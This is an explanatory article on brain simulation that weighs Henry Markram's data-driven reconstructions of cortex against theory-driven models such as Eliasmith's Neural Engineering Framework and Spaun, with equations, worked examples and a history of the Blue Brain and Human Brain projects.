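# Henry Markram's case for building brain models from biological detail, and the theory-driven alternative

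## Kinds of brain model and the history of Markram's project

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates the electrical activity of a network of neurons over time. Researchers disagree about how much biology such a program needs. Henry Markram, a South African-born neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), holds that the way to understand the brain is to rebuild it in software from measurements of its smallest working parts. He founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to do this for rodents, and later started the much larger Human Brain Project. Other modellers start with a theory of what the brain computes, or use neurons simple enough to describe with one equation and one rule. Many of them think most of the detail in Markram's models is wasted effort.

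### What a simulation calculates

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. Branching fibres called dendrites collect incoming signals, and a long fibre called the axon carries the cell's own signal away. At rest, the inside of the cell is at roughly −65 millivolts relative to the outside. Ion channels are proteins in the cell's membrane that form pores for charged atoms such as sodium and potassium, and many of them open or close depending on the voltage. If the voltage rises far enough, sodium channels open rapidly and drive it up sharply, then potassium channels open and bring it back down. This pulse lasts about a millisecond and is called a spike, or action potential. A synapse is a junction between two neurons. When a spike arrives there, the sending cell usually releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell and slightly raises or lowers its voltage.

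To simulate a neuron, a modeller writes an equation for how fast its voltage changes, then has a computer calculate the voltage a fraction of a millisecond later and repeat this step many thousands of times. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the first good equations of this kind in 1952, for a giant axon in the squid. *The scientific case for brain simulations* (Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Hodgkin and Huxley solved the equations on a hand-operated calculating machine because Cambridge's computer was out of service for six months. The single cell is fairly well understood, but there is still no accepted theory of how millions of cells together produce perception or thought. Without one, nobody can be sure which features of the cell a network model can leave out.

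### Three levels of neuron model

Einevoll and colleagues sort network models into three levels of detail. At the most detailed level is the compartmental neuron. The modeller takes the cell's real branching shape and cuts it into many short segments, each with its own voltage and its own ion channels. For segment *j* the equation is

$$C_j \frac{dV_j}{dt} = -\sum_k g_k\,(V_j - E_k) + \sum_n \frac{V_n - V_j}{R_{jn}}$$

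The left side is the segment's capacitance (how much charge its membrane stores per volt) times the rate at which its voltage changes. The first sum on the right is the current through the channels, including open synapses. Each type of channel *k* has a conductance *g*, which measures how easily current passes, and a voltage *E* towards which it pulls the cell. The second sum is the current flowing in from neighbouring segments *n* through the resistance *R* between them.

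Most of the computation goes into calculating *g*, which changes as channels open and shut. Each type of channel needs its own equations for the fraction open at a given moment. A cell with 300 segments and ten types of channel in each therefore needs several thousand equations, all solved together.

The modeller has to supply the cell's three-dimensional shape, the capacitance of its membrane, the resistance of its interior, the types of channel present, how quickly each type responds to voltage, and how dense each type is in every part of the dendritic tree. Channel densities on the thin dendrites are very hard to measure. Modellers commonly adjust them until the model cell fires like a recorded one, so these densities are free parameters, meaning values that no measurement fixes.

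A point neuron has no shape at all and only one voltage. The standard version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t), \qquad \text{if } V \ge V_{\text{threshold}}:\ \text{spike, then } V \to V_{\text{reset}}$$

Input current *I* pushes the voltage up, and the leak pulls it back towards rest at a speed set by the time constant *τ*. The equation doesn't generate spikes. Instead, the program records a spike when the voltage crosses the threshold, then resets the voltage. Suppose the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, *τ* is 20 milliseconds, and a steady current would eventually raise the voltage by 30 millivolts. The cell then takes 20 × ln 2, or about 14 milliseconds, to go from rest to threshold, and if it resets to rest, it fires about 70 times a second. A current that could raise the voltage by only 14 millivolts would never make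 the cell fire.

An experimenter can estimate every parameter in that equation (the time constant, the resistance, and the resting, threshold and reset voltages) by injecting current at the cell body and recording the response. Einevoll and colleagues report that point neurons, despite their simplicity, reproduce the recorded spikes of real cells under injected current extremely well, and they warn that extra biological detail does not by itself make a model more realistic. However, a point neuron cannot represent where on the cell an input arrives. Two inputs on the same dendritic branch can interact differently from two on separate branches, and only a model with branches can show whether this matters to the network.

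The coarsest level drops individual neurons. A population firing-rate model has one number, *r*, for the average activity of a whole group of cells:

$$\tau \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + F(w\,r + I)$$

Here *w* is the strength with which the group excites or inhibits itself, *I* is input from elsewhere, and *F* is the curve that turns total input into a firing rate. Modellers need that curve and the coupling strengths between groups, and they usually tune both to brain scans or other signals that average over many cells. Destexhe (2021) says in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* that some whole-brain models of this kind run on a laptop.

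Networks of compartmental or point neurons also need a wiring diagram that specifies how many cells of each type there are, which connect to which, how strongly, and how those strengths change with use. The data for this are poor, and better neuron equations don't supply what is missing. Einevoll and colleagues, who all belonged to the Human Brain Project and one of whom worked at Blue Brain, concede that missing measurements of synaptic strength and plasticity leave the first large models as "nothing more than plausible skeleton models".

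### Two questions inside "bottom-up versus top-down"

People in this dispute usually call Markram's method bottom-up and its rival top-down, or theory-driven. Bottom-up modellers build from measured parts and their connections, and expect larger-scale behaviour to follow. Theory-driven modellers start from a hypothesis about what the brain computes and arrange neurons to perform that computation. The labels combine two separate distinctions, which are how detailed the neurons are and whether the network's structure is based on measurement or on an idea about its function.

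Brain models can vary independently in the detail of their neurons, the source of their structure and their size. Blue Brain combines compartmental neurons with a structure taken from data. The Potjans-Diesmann model of a patch of cortex is just as data-driven but uses point neurons. IBM's cat-scale simulation of 2009 also connected point neurons according to anatomical data, but used far more of them. Spaun, from Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada, also uses point neurons, but its designers derived the connections from a theory of what each part should compute. The remaining combination, detailed neurons that carry out a functional theory, is also possible.

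Destexhe, a computational neuroscientist in Paris and a founding member of the Human Brain Project, relies on this separation when he defends bottom-up work. He compares it to statistical physics, which explains solids, liquids and gases from interacting molecules, and he points to networks of simplified neurons in which decision-making and distinct brain states emerged from the interactions. If he is right, the success of such networks is evidence against the need for Markram's level of detail, but not against bottom-up modelling. Likewise, a data-driven network that does nothing useful may have good neuron models but bad wiring, or may not have been given a task.

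### From synapse experiments to Blue Brain

Markram first became known for his laboratory experiments. He started in psychiatry at the University of Cape Town but left because, he later said, it would never show how the brain worked. After training in Israel, the United States and Germany, he joined the Weizmann Institute in Israel in 1995. In his best-known experiment, published in 1997, he made two connected neurons from rat cortex fire in a controlled order. The synapse between them strengthened when the sending cell fired about ten milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weakened when the order was reversed. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, a critic of the later simulations, credits him in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* as one of the first to systematically vary the delay between the two cells' firing.

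By then, Waldrop reports in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* (*Nature*, 2012), Markram had decided that another 25 years of such discoveries would not produce an understanding of the brain. He wanted to put everyone's findings into one working model. EPFL recruited him in 2002 and in 2005 installed an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, on which Blue Brain began. The project drew on results from some 20,000 experiments on rat cortex. The team had a model of a single neuron by the end of 2005, and by 2008 it had linked about 10,000 model neurons into a cortical column, a tube-shaped piece of cortex. By early 2012 it was simulating 100 connected columns. Kevan Martin, a neuroscientist in Zurich, objected that year that the simulated tissue had no input from the senses and no output to the rest of the brain. In 2015 the team published its main scientific result, a digital reconstruction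 of about 31,000 rat neurons. "Digital reconstruction" is Markram's term for tissue rebuilt in software, with rules filling the gaps in the data.

Markram made the promise that made him famous well before that paper, at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford on 22 July 2009. He presented four years of work on a small part of the rodent brain as a proof of concept, and announced that his team was now scaling up to the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he told the audience, adding that if it worked, he would send a hologram to TED to talk to them (Markram, *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*). He had not succeeded by the talk's tenth anniversary (Orbiter, 2019).

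A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than eight million times as many as the 2008 column. Markram's plan depended on growth in computing power. According to Waldrop, it required roughly 10¹⁸ operations per second, which Markram expected machines to reach in the 2020s. They did in 2022, and this part of his forecast held up best. Markram later told Yong (2019) that he had never meant the simulation to do much, and had pitched it as a way for scientists to test hypotheses without using an animal. That account is hard to reconcile with his forecast of a talking hologram.

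### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's proposal for the Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, each with a promised budget of €1 billion. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project eventually received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. According to the article, the project aimed to simulate the whole human brain and did not succeed.

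Destexhe thinks this confuses two projects. Simulating an entire brain cell by cell was the aim of Blue Brain, he writes, and took up perhaps a tenth of the Human Brain Project's budget and effort. The rest went to simpler models, brain atlases, databases, medical informatics, robotics and computer chips modelled on neurons, and much of it came from a separate line of European research that Markram had not led. Destexhe is defending his own project, and the tenth is his estimate. His account is consistent with Einevoll and colleagues, a paper he co-authored, which presents the project's main product as general-purpose simulation software that can run anybody's model. Markram himself was a source of the confusion, since Scientific American reports that he said the Human Brain Project would be able to simulate the human brain at the cellular level within a decade.

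Markram quickly lost control of the project. In March 2014 its three-man executive committee, which included Markram, forced through a decision to drop research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of functions such as memory and language. Destexhe, who hosted the meeting, recalls that nearly half the project opposed the move. A network of 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest to the Commission. An independent committee recommended restoring cognitive neuroscience, and in February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the executive committee with a larger body. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, blames Markram for overpromising, but also blames the project's structure, because a consortium of more than a hundred institutions needed one leader with a realisable plan.

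The two projects were separate in practice from then on. The Human Brain Project stopped trying to simulate the human brain at cellular resolution and pursued whole-brain models made of populations of neurons. It closed in September 2023, leaving a detailed atlas of the human brain and EBRAINS, an online platform of data and simulation tools.

### The end of Blue Brain and what followed

Blue Brain continued with about 20 million francs a year in Swiss federal money and aimed to model a smaller animal's brain, the mouse's. Around 2020 its leaders expected a draft reconstruction of the whole mouse brain between 2024 and 2028, according to Technology Networks' *Simulating the Brain*. The project closed in December 2024. EPFL's *Blue Brain Project* page says the mission is complete because the team developed all the main algorithms for building faithful digital copies of a brain, in more than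 18 million lines of code. Having those algorithms does not mean having a model of the mouse brain that has been checked against a real one. Markram later described the results more modestly, telling The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* shortly before the World Economic Forum of January 2026 that his teams had built parts of the mouse and rat brains and small pieces of the human one.

Markram now pursues this work through two organizations. In 2025 he and his wife, the neuroscientist Kamila Markram, launched the Open Brain Institute, a non-profit that gives researchers Blue Brain's software and data through online virtual laboratories. EPFL confirms that an independent foundation took on this role.

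The other is inait, a Swiss company he co-founded and chairs, which aims to turn digital brains into commercial artificial intelligence. Silicon Republic's *Microsoft and Swiss start-up to commercialise AI digital brain tech* (2025) dates its founding to 2017. In March 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced a collaboration with inait on finance and robotics products that would run on Microsoft's cloud service. Markram told The Innovator that the company had raised an initial 65 million dollars and had solved how the brain learns cause and effect. He said a forecasting product was ready for release in 2026 and that software for full-scale robotics would follow early the next year. Neither the announcement nor the interview includes a test result, so the claim about cause and effect rests on Markram's word.

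## Markram's argument for reconstructing the brain from data

Markram has made his case in pieces, in papers and interviews from 2006 onwards. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Molecular and cellular details change what a brain does, so a model without them cannot answer many important questions, above all about disease.
2. The brain is too complex for experiments alone to map.
3. Modellers can fill the gaps with general rules drawn from sparse data, because biological quantities constrain one another.
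4. Once the parts and their connections are right, the brain's functions will emerge in the simulation, where researchers can study them.

If all four claims are true, neuroscientists should start building brain models with the data they have, without waiting for a complete map or an accepted theory.

### Why the detail is supposed to matter

In *The Markram Interviews Part One*, Mackenzie asked Markram why theoretical neuroscientists object to his method. He answered that they try to understand a complex system by removing detail until only an essence remains, and he gave examples of the details they would lose. A mutation in one of the brain's roughly 20,000 genes can change someone's personality. A phosphate molecule attached to the right spot on a protein can help store a memory. Neurons that connect to too many others may cause autism.

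In the paper that set out Blue Brain's programme, Markram (2006) also objected that a network of point neurons can perform a task without showing that the brain does it the same way, because there are always many ways to engineer a function. He expected a detailed model to reveal which features of a circuit are most vulnerable, and therefore where a disease might start and where a treatment might act.

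The premise is strongest on disease and drugs. If a drug blocks one type of potassium channel, a model without that channel can't simulate the drug's effect on it. The premise is weaker on how the brain computes, because computation need not depend on everything that affects the brain. Cutting off the blood supply stops thought within seconds, but few people would conclude that a theory of thinking has to include the arteries. Markram's examples show that genes, proteins and connection numbers affect the brain, but not which of these a model of memory or perception has to contain.

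Seung, in Scientific American, says there is plenty of evidence that a very crude model approximates many neurons well, though he grants that simple models miss many complexities of real neurons and fail badly for some cells. In this "weighted voting" model, a cell adds up its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its synapse, and fires if the total is high enough. His example of a nervous system that needs detailed cell models is that of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Its 300 neurons fall into about 100 types, and most don't spike, so nearly every cell needs its own model. The human brain has far fewer cell types than cells, and Seung concludes that much more of the information lies in the wiring than in the cell models.

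One of Blue Brain's own results also suggests that cell models could be simpler. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, fitted ion channel densities to a neuron of one shape and then transplanted them into neurons of other shapes. Among inhibitory neurons of the same type, about 80% of the new cells still fired like recorded ones, and about 60% did when the densities were transplanted into a different inhibitory type. The team concluded that at this age a cell's electrical behaviour is relatively independent of its exact shape. However, the test mostly measured how cells respond to injected current, and shape may still affect how dendrites combine thousands of separate inputs.

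Markram also accepts leaving out some detail. In 2006 he accepted that nobody could simulate a brain atom by atom, and argued that models at the molecular or cellular level can capture what the lower levels contribute. He also planned to use point neurons in some regions of a whole-brain model where data were scarce. So he and his critics disagree about how much detail to include, and the first premise doesn't settle that. His team built its models at a higher level than the genes and phosphates he mentioned in his interview.

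### What experiments cannot reach

Frackowiak and Markram give the fullest version of the second premise in *The future of human cerebral cartography* (2015). A complete map of one human brain would have to cover about 10¹¹ neurons, a similar number of other cells, and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each of them a complex molecular machine. Brains also differ between individuals and species, and change with age, health and experience. They conclude that no one will be able to map all the relevant cells and connections in the foreseeable future.

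Markram's favourite example is a piece of rat cortex the size of a pinhead, in which his team distinguishes 55 types of neuron by shape and layer. Each type could in principle form synapses onto every type, including its own, which makes 55 × 55 = 3,025 possible types of connection. He told Mackenzie that neuroscientists had needed about 40 years to map around 20 of them, and that each one took years and cost more than a million dollars. At that rate, the rest would take another 6,000 years.

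Electron microscopy has since made mapping the wiring look more feasible. Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture*, analysed a dense map of a piece of mouse visual cortex that includes 45,598 excitatory neurons, which raise the voltage of the cells they contact. But they could use the outgoing connections of only 1,680 neurons, whose axons had passed proofreading. They also report that an extensive survey of mouse visual cortex found no connections between pyramidal cells (the main excitatory type) in layer 5, while the electron microscope map gives a connection probability of 6.5%. And an image of a synapse doesn't show how the two cells fire. The second premise is therefore still sound for a model that needs shapes, wiring and physiology together, but it doesn't follow that rules can supply what is missing.

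Markram thinks reconstructing the brain requires computers for the same reason that artificial intelligence works. AI beats people at many tasks, he told Mackenzie, because it can look at many more variables, and a simulation can likewise track trillions of parameters where a scientist can follow a few. He expected simulation eventually to disrupt experimental neuroscience as AI was disrupting abilities people had thought of as very human. He described modern AI as the automation of functions that turn out to be predictable. The analogy is loose, since an AI system gets its parameters by training against a measurable goal, while Blue Brain's parameters came from experiments and rules. Markram did not expect simulation to replace experiments, and said that "one can't prove anything definitively in simulations."

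### How one measurement constrains another

The third premise carries most of the weight, and Reimann, King and colleagues (2015), in *An algorithm to predict the connectome of neural microcircuits*, put part of it into an equation. (A connectome is a complete wiring diagram, and a microcircuit is a small block of cortex with tens of thousands of connected neurons.) Synapses form at swellings on the axon called boutons, so the length of an axon and the spacing of its boutons limit how many synapses it can make. In slightly simplified notation, for a neuron of type *a*:

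$$\sum_b S_{ab}\,P_{ab}\,N_b = L_a\,B_a$$

On the right, *L* is the length of the axon and *B* is the number of boutons per micrometre. On the left, *N* is the number of cells of type *b* within reach, *P* is the probability of connecting to any one of them, and *S* is the average number of synapses per connection. The sum runs over all target types.

An axon 10,000 micrometres long with 0.2 boutons per micrometre has room for about 2,000 synapses. If it makes ten synapses with each partner, it can have 200 partners, so each additional partner of one type means one fewer of another. Reimann and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, in which each number filled in narrows the choices for the rest. But the equation fixes only the sum of the products of *S* and *P* over all the unknown types. The team needed further rules to get separate values for each of 3,025 types.

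### How the team built the 2015 reconstruction

Markram and colleagues modelled part of the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, in two-week-old rats. They measured the thickness of the cortex in six animals, about 2.1 millimetres on average, and made the modelled block just wide enough for the dendrites at its centre to reach nearly their full density. The result was a hexagonal column of 0.29 cubic millimetres. Published estimates of neuron density ran from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the number of synapses. The team counted again and found about 109,000, which gives the column about 31,000 neurons. This is a strong example of the third premise, because the team found an error in one kind of data by comparing it with another.

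The laboratory had recorded and stained more than 14,000 neurons in brain slices. Experts could classify 2,052 of them by shape and trace 1,009 in three dimensions. They found 55 shape types and 11 patterns of firing, which occur in 207 combinations. Slicing cuts off branches, so software regrew the missing ends. It then made varied copies of each cell by slightly changing the angles and lengths of its branches. To give the model cells their electrical behaviour, a program spread up to 13 classes of ion channel over each one and searched for the densities that best reproduced recorded features such as the height and frequency of spikes. The team then tested the model cells with other stimuli and kept the roughly 40% that behaved like real ones.

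Another program put each cell at a random position within its proper layer and chose a shape whose branches reached the right neighbouring layers. The column did not yet have any synapses.

To wire it, the software looked for every place where an axon passed close enough to another cell to form a synapse, within 2.5 micrometres for excitatory synapses and 0.5 for inhibitory ones. It found about 600 million such contacts. According to Reimann and colleagues, turning them all into synapses would have packed about 18 times too many onto each axon. Deleting contacts at random until the density was right didn't work either, because most connected pairs were left with a single synapse, while real connected pairs in this tissue have several. So the algorithm deletes in three steps:

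1. It removes a fraction of contacts at random, which gets rid of pairs with far too many.
2. It removes every connection that has too few contacts left.
3. It removes whole connections at random until the number of boutons per micrometre is realistic. The team treats the discarded connections as a reserve that a living brain could use to rewire itself.

About 37 million synapses remained, forming 8 million connections of 1,941 types, out of 3,025 possible types. Markram rounds the number of types to "around 2,000" in interviews. Most of these types are predictions that nobody has checked in tissue.

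The team also had to model the physiology of the synapses. They sorted synapses into six kinds, according to whether they strengthen, weaken or stay about the same during a burst of spikes, and used five rules to assign one of these kinds to connections without data. Published values for synaptic conductance made the simulated responses too weak. The team argued that the original experiments had underestimated conductance, and raised it until the responses matched recordings, about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones. They then applied average values to the connections nobody had measured. For ten connection types not used in this adjustment, simulated and recorded responses agreed moderately well (a correlation of 0.6, where 1 is perfect).

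The team estimated that the 37 million synapses are only a fifth of those in the real tissue. The other 147 million or so belong to axons that arrive from outside. The reconstruction included about 2 million of these, from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. It omitted glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), blood vessels, the chemicals that adjust whole networks at once, and synaptic plasticity, so it could not learn. Markram's 2006 plan had included rules for plasticity.

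### How far the inferred wiring can be trusted

*A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* traces the idea of inferring connections from the shapes of cells back more than a century to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. Seung objected to the modern version, Peters' rule, which holds that axons and dendrites touch by accident and that a synapse forms at each contact with some fixed probability. He pointed out that researchers had already found violations of the rule and said he expected many more. He argued that if the wiring is wrong, the simulation will be wrong too, however realistic its neurons are.

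The 2015 algorithm is better than a coin toss, since Reimann and colleagues tried the simple form of Peters' rule and rejected it. It is less clear how well they tested their replacement. Markram told Mackenzie that the team drew four rules from a few of the 20 or so known connection types and validated them on the others. But the published method has five rules, and the team used the same 38 known types both to fit curves relating contacts to synapses and to check the predicted numbers of synapses. The resulting correlation of 0.87 therefore mostly measures how well the curves fit. Connection probabilities are a fairer test, because the algorithm doesn't use them. For 14 types with data, predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.71.

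The largest error in that comparison concerns Martinotti cells, a type of inhibitory neuron. In the model, they had a 10% chance of connecting to a nearby large pyramidal cell in layer 5, compared with 33% in experiments. Reimann and colleagues replied that a higher figure would require these cells to have about twice as much axon, which would produce more inhibitory synapses than microscopists find, and they suggested re-examining the experiments. They may be right, as the recount of neurons shows. But if modelers can attribute every mismatch to faulty data, it is hard to say what evidence would show that the model's rules are wrong.

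The newer electron microscope map allows a more direct check, and it supports each side on a different class of cells. In the 2026 study, Reimann and colleagues predicted that if an excitatory neuron connects to one cell, it is more likely to connect to that cell's nearest neighbour, because its axon is already there. They found this pattern both in a network of contacts built from rat neurons and in the real mouse wiring, so geometry explains part of the structure of excitatory wiring. However, only 5% to 10% of potential connections are real, and geometry alone cannot identify them. The study left out inhibitory wiring because inhibitory neurons prefer particular types of cell and particular parts of a cell. Contact-based models need extra rules to reproduce these preferences, so Seung was right about inhibitory cells. Modellers have continued to use the contact-based method. *Community-based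 reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus* applied it to a different brain region and obtained 821 million synapses.

Seung also objects that Blue Brain had no clear criterion of success. He writes that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim the result is like a brain, and that until a simulation is close to the real thing, its makers need some way to know they are going in the right direction. The 2015 paper addresses this with a long list of comparisons with experiments, which is much better than nothing but doesn't set a threshold for success.

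### Whether measured parameters are free

A model overfits when it has so many adjustable parameters that it can match almost any data, so a match proves little. Markram told Mackenzie that theorists raise this objection against him, and that they are right about their own kind of model. He said that parameters are free if they are too simplified to correspond to anything in biology. Parameters that come from measurements "are not free at all", because they have to stay within the range found in the brain and because every other parameter helps to constrain them. He used genes as an illustration. Each type of neuron uses roughly half of the 20,000 available genes, and there are more ways to choose 10,000 genes from 20,000 than there are particles in the universe, yet biology uses only a minute subset of these combinations.

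The illustration shows that evolution has narrowed the possibilities, but not that a modeller knows which ones remain. The contrast with simple models is also partly backwards, since the detailed neuron model is the one whose channel densities mostly have to be fitted.

The 2015 paper says its simulations reproduce experiments "without parameter tuning". This refers to the finished network, which the team did not readjust to match each new experiment, although they ran those comparisons at calcium levels close to a switch in the network's behaviour. They had already tuned channel densities and synaptic conductances for single cells and pairs of cells, so the measurements alone did not determine the parts. Fitting the parts and then testing the whole is not circular, and a good result in the second stage is real evidence.

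Measuring a parameter's range also leaves its exact value open, and a model with thousands of such ranges allows an enormous number of combinations. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder studied a small circuit that produces a steady rhythm in the stomach of crabs and lobsters. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of it, varying the synaptic strengths and membrane properties. Widely different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms, so a modeller who found one of them could not have told from the rhythm whether it was the one the animal uses.

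This could help Markram's case, because if many settings give the same activity, a reconstruction may behave normally even when many of its values are wrong. His team found that the network's main patterns of activity survived changes in layer thickness, cell density and the details of the wiring. But it is a problem for modelling disease, where the first premise is strongest. Two circuits that behave alike in health can respond differently when a drug blocks a channel or a mutation weakens a synapse, because they depend on that channel or synapse to different degrees. To predict the response, a modeller needs the right combination of values, which matching normal activity cannot identify. Markram's reply counters the claim that his parameters could take any value, but it doesn't show that the data determine them.

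### Function from correct parts

The fourth premise concerns emergence, in which a whole network shows behaviour that nobody wrote into its parts. Markram argued in 2006 that nobody can understand molecules by studying only atoms, or cells by studying only proteins, and that understanding the brain likewise requires putting its components together. He had a good precedent in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, in which the spike emerges from two types of ion channel. He expected more behaviour to emerge as neurons formed circuits and circuits formed brain regions, eventually including intelligence. Bend Bulletin's *Bringing a virtual brain to life* (2013) quotes what he told himself when he first heard about IBM's supercomputer, "If I build in enough biological detail, it would behave like a real brain."

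On this view, a modeller doesn't have to know beforehand what a circuit is for. Markram wrote that most modellers engineer one specific function, whereas a biological design might turn out to have a range of functions. Once a model showed such behaviour, researchers could change one channel, cell type or pathway at a time to work out what each contributes.

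## Models that start from function or from simpler neurons

Chris Eliasmith rejects Markram's fourth premise. In a *Nature* report excerpted by The Brains Blog, he said that "throwing a lot of neurons together and hoping something interesting emerges" didn't seem a plausible way to understand the brain. He instead decides first what a group of neurons should compute, then calculates the connections that will make them compute it.

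### From a computation to connection weights

Eliasmith and Charles Anderson published this method, the Neural Engineering Framework, in 2003. Stewart (2012), in *A Technical Overview of the Neural Engineering Framework*, calls it a "neural compiler". It turns an equation into synaptic strengths, much as an ordinary compiler turns code into machine instructions.

Suppose a group of neurons has to represent a number *x* between −1 and 1. Neuron *i* fires at the rate

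$$a_i(x) = G[\alpha_i\, e_i \cdot x + J_i]$$

The encoder *e* is the neuron's preferred direction. The neuron fires faster as *x* rises if *e* is +1, and as *x* falls if *e* is −1. The gain *α* sets how strongly the neuron responds, *J* is a constant background current, and *G* is the curve that turns input current into a firing rate. *G* depends on the type of neuron, so the method works with point neurons or detailed ones. If the group represents several numbers at once, *x* and *e* become vectors.

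To read the value back, the modeller adds up the firing rates, each multiplied by a number called a decoder:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i d_i\, a_i(x)$$

A computer finds the decoders by least squares. It takes many sample values of *x*, works out how fast each neuron fires at each one, and picks the decoders that make the total squared error smallest. To compute some function of *x*, such as its square, it fits the decoders to that function instead. The weight of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the next group is then

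$$w_{ij} = \alpha_j\, e_j \cdot d_i$$

For example, two neurons might have encoders of +1 and −1, each with a gain of 100 and no background current. *G* leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At *x* = 0.5, the first neuron fires 50 times a second and the second is silent. At *x* = −0.5, their firing rates swap. Decoders of 0.01 and −0.01 recover *x* exactly, while setting both decoders to 0.01 gives its absolute value.

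A third cell, with a gain of 100 and an encoder of +1, can represent the absolute value of *x* if both cells connect to it. Each connection has a weight of 100 × 1 × 0.01 = 1. When *x* is −0.5, the second cell fires 50 times a second, so the third receives an input of 50 and also fires 50 times a second, which stands for 0.5.

The same pair computes *x*² badly. Fitting to the points −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 gives each neuron a decoder of 0.009, so the estimate at *x* = 0.5 is 0.45 instead of 0.25. More neurons, with different thresholds, do better. Nengo's *The NEF algorithm*, a tutorial for the software Eliasmith's group uses, computes *x*² with 50 neurons connected to 40 others. In the run it prints, the output is 0.95 when the correct value is 0.995, and 0.02 when the correct value is 0.006. The output is less accurate while the input is changing quickly, partly because each spike's effect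 on the receiving cell fades over about a tenth of a second.

The tutorial's program calculates all 2,000 weights from 50 decoders and 40 encoders, then applies each receiving neuron's gain to its total input. Bekolay, Bergstra and colleagues (2014) point out in *Nengo* that this amounts to a hypothesis that the synaptic strengths between two groups of cells in the brain can be broken down into a few simpler factors. Modellers can also connect a group to itself. If the neurons feed back the value they represent, they hold it after the input stops, which gives the model a short-term memory.

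*Memristors for the Curious Outsiders*, a 2018 review, raises the concern that the decoders in this method might do all the computing and leave the neurons with a marginal role. The two-neuron example partly supports this, since changing one decoder changed the output from *x* to its absolute value while the neurons stayed the same. But no choice of decoders could produce *x*² from those two cells, because the neurons determine which functions can be decoded.

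### Semantic pointers

The framework can implement almost any computation, so it doesn't specify which ones the brain performs. Eliasmith proposed the Semantic Pointer Architecture to do that. A semantic pointer is a vector, represented by the firing of a group of neurons, that compresses a richer representation. For example, the model's visual areas reduce a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit to a much shorter vector that still identifies the digit. Its motor areas expand a short vector into a detailed arm movement.

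The architecture also needs a way to combine vectors, because remembering the list 4, 3, 2, 6 means remembering which digit came where. It binds each digit to a position by an operation called circular convolution, written ⊗, and adds the results:

$$\text{LIST} = \text{FOUR}\otimes P_1 + \text{THREE}\otimes P_2 + \text{TWO}\otimes P_3 + \text{SIX}\otimes P_4$$

$$(a \otimes b)_k = \sum_{m} a_m\, b_{(k-m)\,\text{mod}\,n}$$

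Here *n* is the length of the vectors. The result has the same length as its inputs, so a list of four digits needs no more neurons than a single digit. To find the third item, the network approximately reverses the binding with *P*₃, which produces a vector close to TWO, plus noise from the other items. Longer lists produce more noise, so the model makes mistakes that no one programmed in.

### What Spaun does

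Eliasmith's group combined the two theories in Spaun, which they described in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012). It has 2.5 million point neurons, about 8 billion connections and four kinds of neurotransmitter. The neurons model about 20 of the roughly 1,000 brain areas that anatomists distinguish. Spaun has one eye, which receives 28-by-28-pixel images, and it answers by writing with a simulated arm that has mass and inertia.

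The experimenter selects a task by showing Spaun the letter A and a number. For list memory (A3), the visual areas compress each digit, and part of the frontal cortex stores it together with its position in the list. When a question mark appears, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions, reroute information so that Spaun unpacks the digits one by one and writes them down. Simulating one second of this took two hours on the computers of 2012, according to Science News' *Simulated brain mimics human quirks*.

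The same network does all eight tasks, in any order. Most of the examples below come from the group's poster *Spaun*, by Bekolay, Stewart and colleagues.

| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy drawing | Redraw a handwritten 2 | Keeps the style of the original |
| Image recognition | Write the digit shown in an image | 94% correct, against about 98% for people |
| Gambling | Choose among three slot machines whose odds change | Choices follow a pattern similar to rats' |
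| List memory | Write back 0 1 5 8 7 3 | Best on the first and last items, as people are |
| Counting | Start at 3 and count on 5 | Longer counts take longer and vary more, as in people |
| Question answering | Give the second number in 0 1 5 8 7 3 | Most errors in the middle of the list, a prediction for people |
| Rapid variable creation | 0014 → 14, 0094 → 94, 0074 → ? | Solved, a first for a neural model according to the group |
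| Fluid reasoning | 1, 11, 111; 4, 44, 444; 5, 55, ? | 88% after adjustment, against 89% for people |

The reasoning scores are less comparable than they look, because people solved visual puzzles from an intelligence test while Spaun solved equivalent ones made of digits. The list-memory comparison is more careful. Eliasmith's group generated 40 versions of Spaun, each with different randomly chosen neurons, and compared them with people on lists of four to seven digits. Of the 22 human averages, one for each position at each list length, 17 fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals.

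The group also compared Spaun's firing patterns with those of animals. In the gambling task, neurons in Spaun's ventral striatum, a part of the basal ganglia involved in reward, changed their firing much as a rat's do while it waits for, approaches and collects a reward. In *Building a Behaving Brain*, Eliasmith reports similar matches with recordings from monkeys doing memory and visual tasks.

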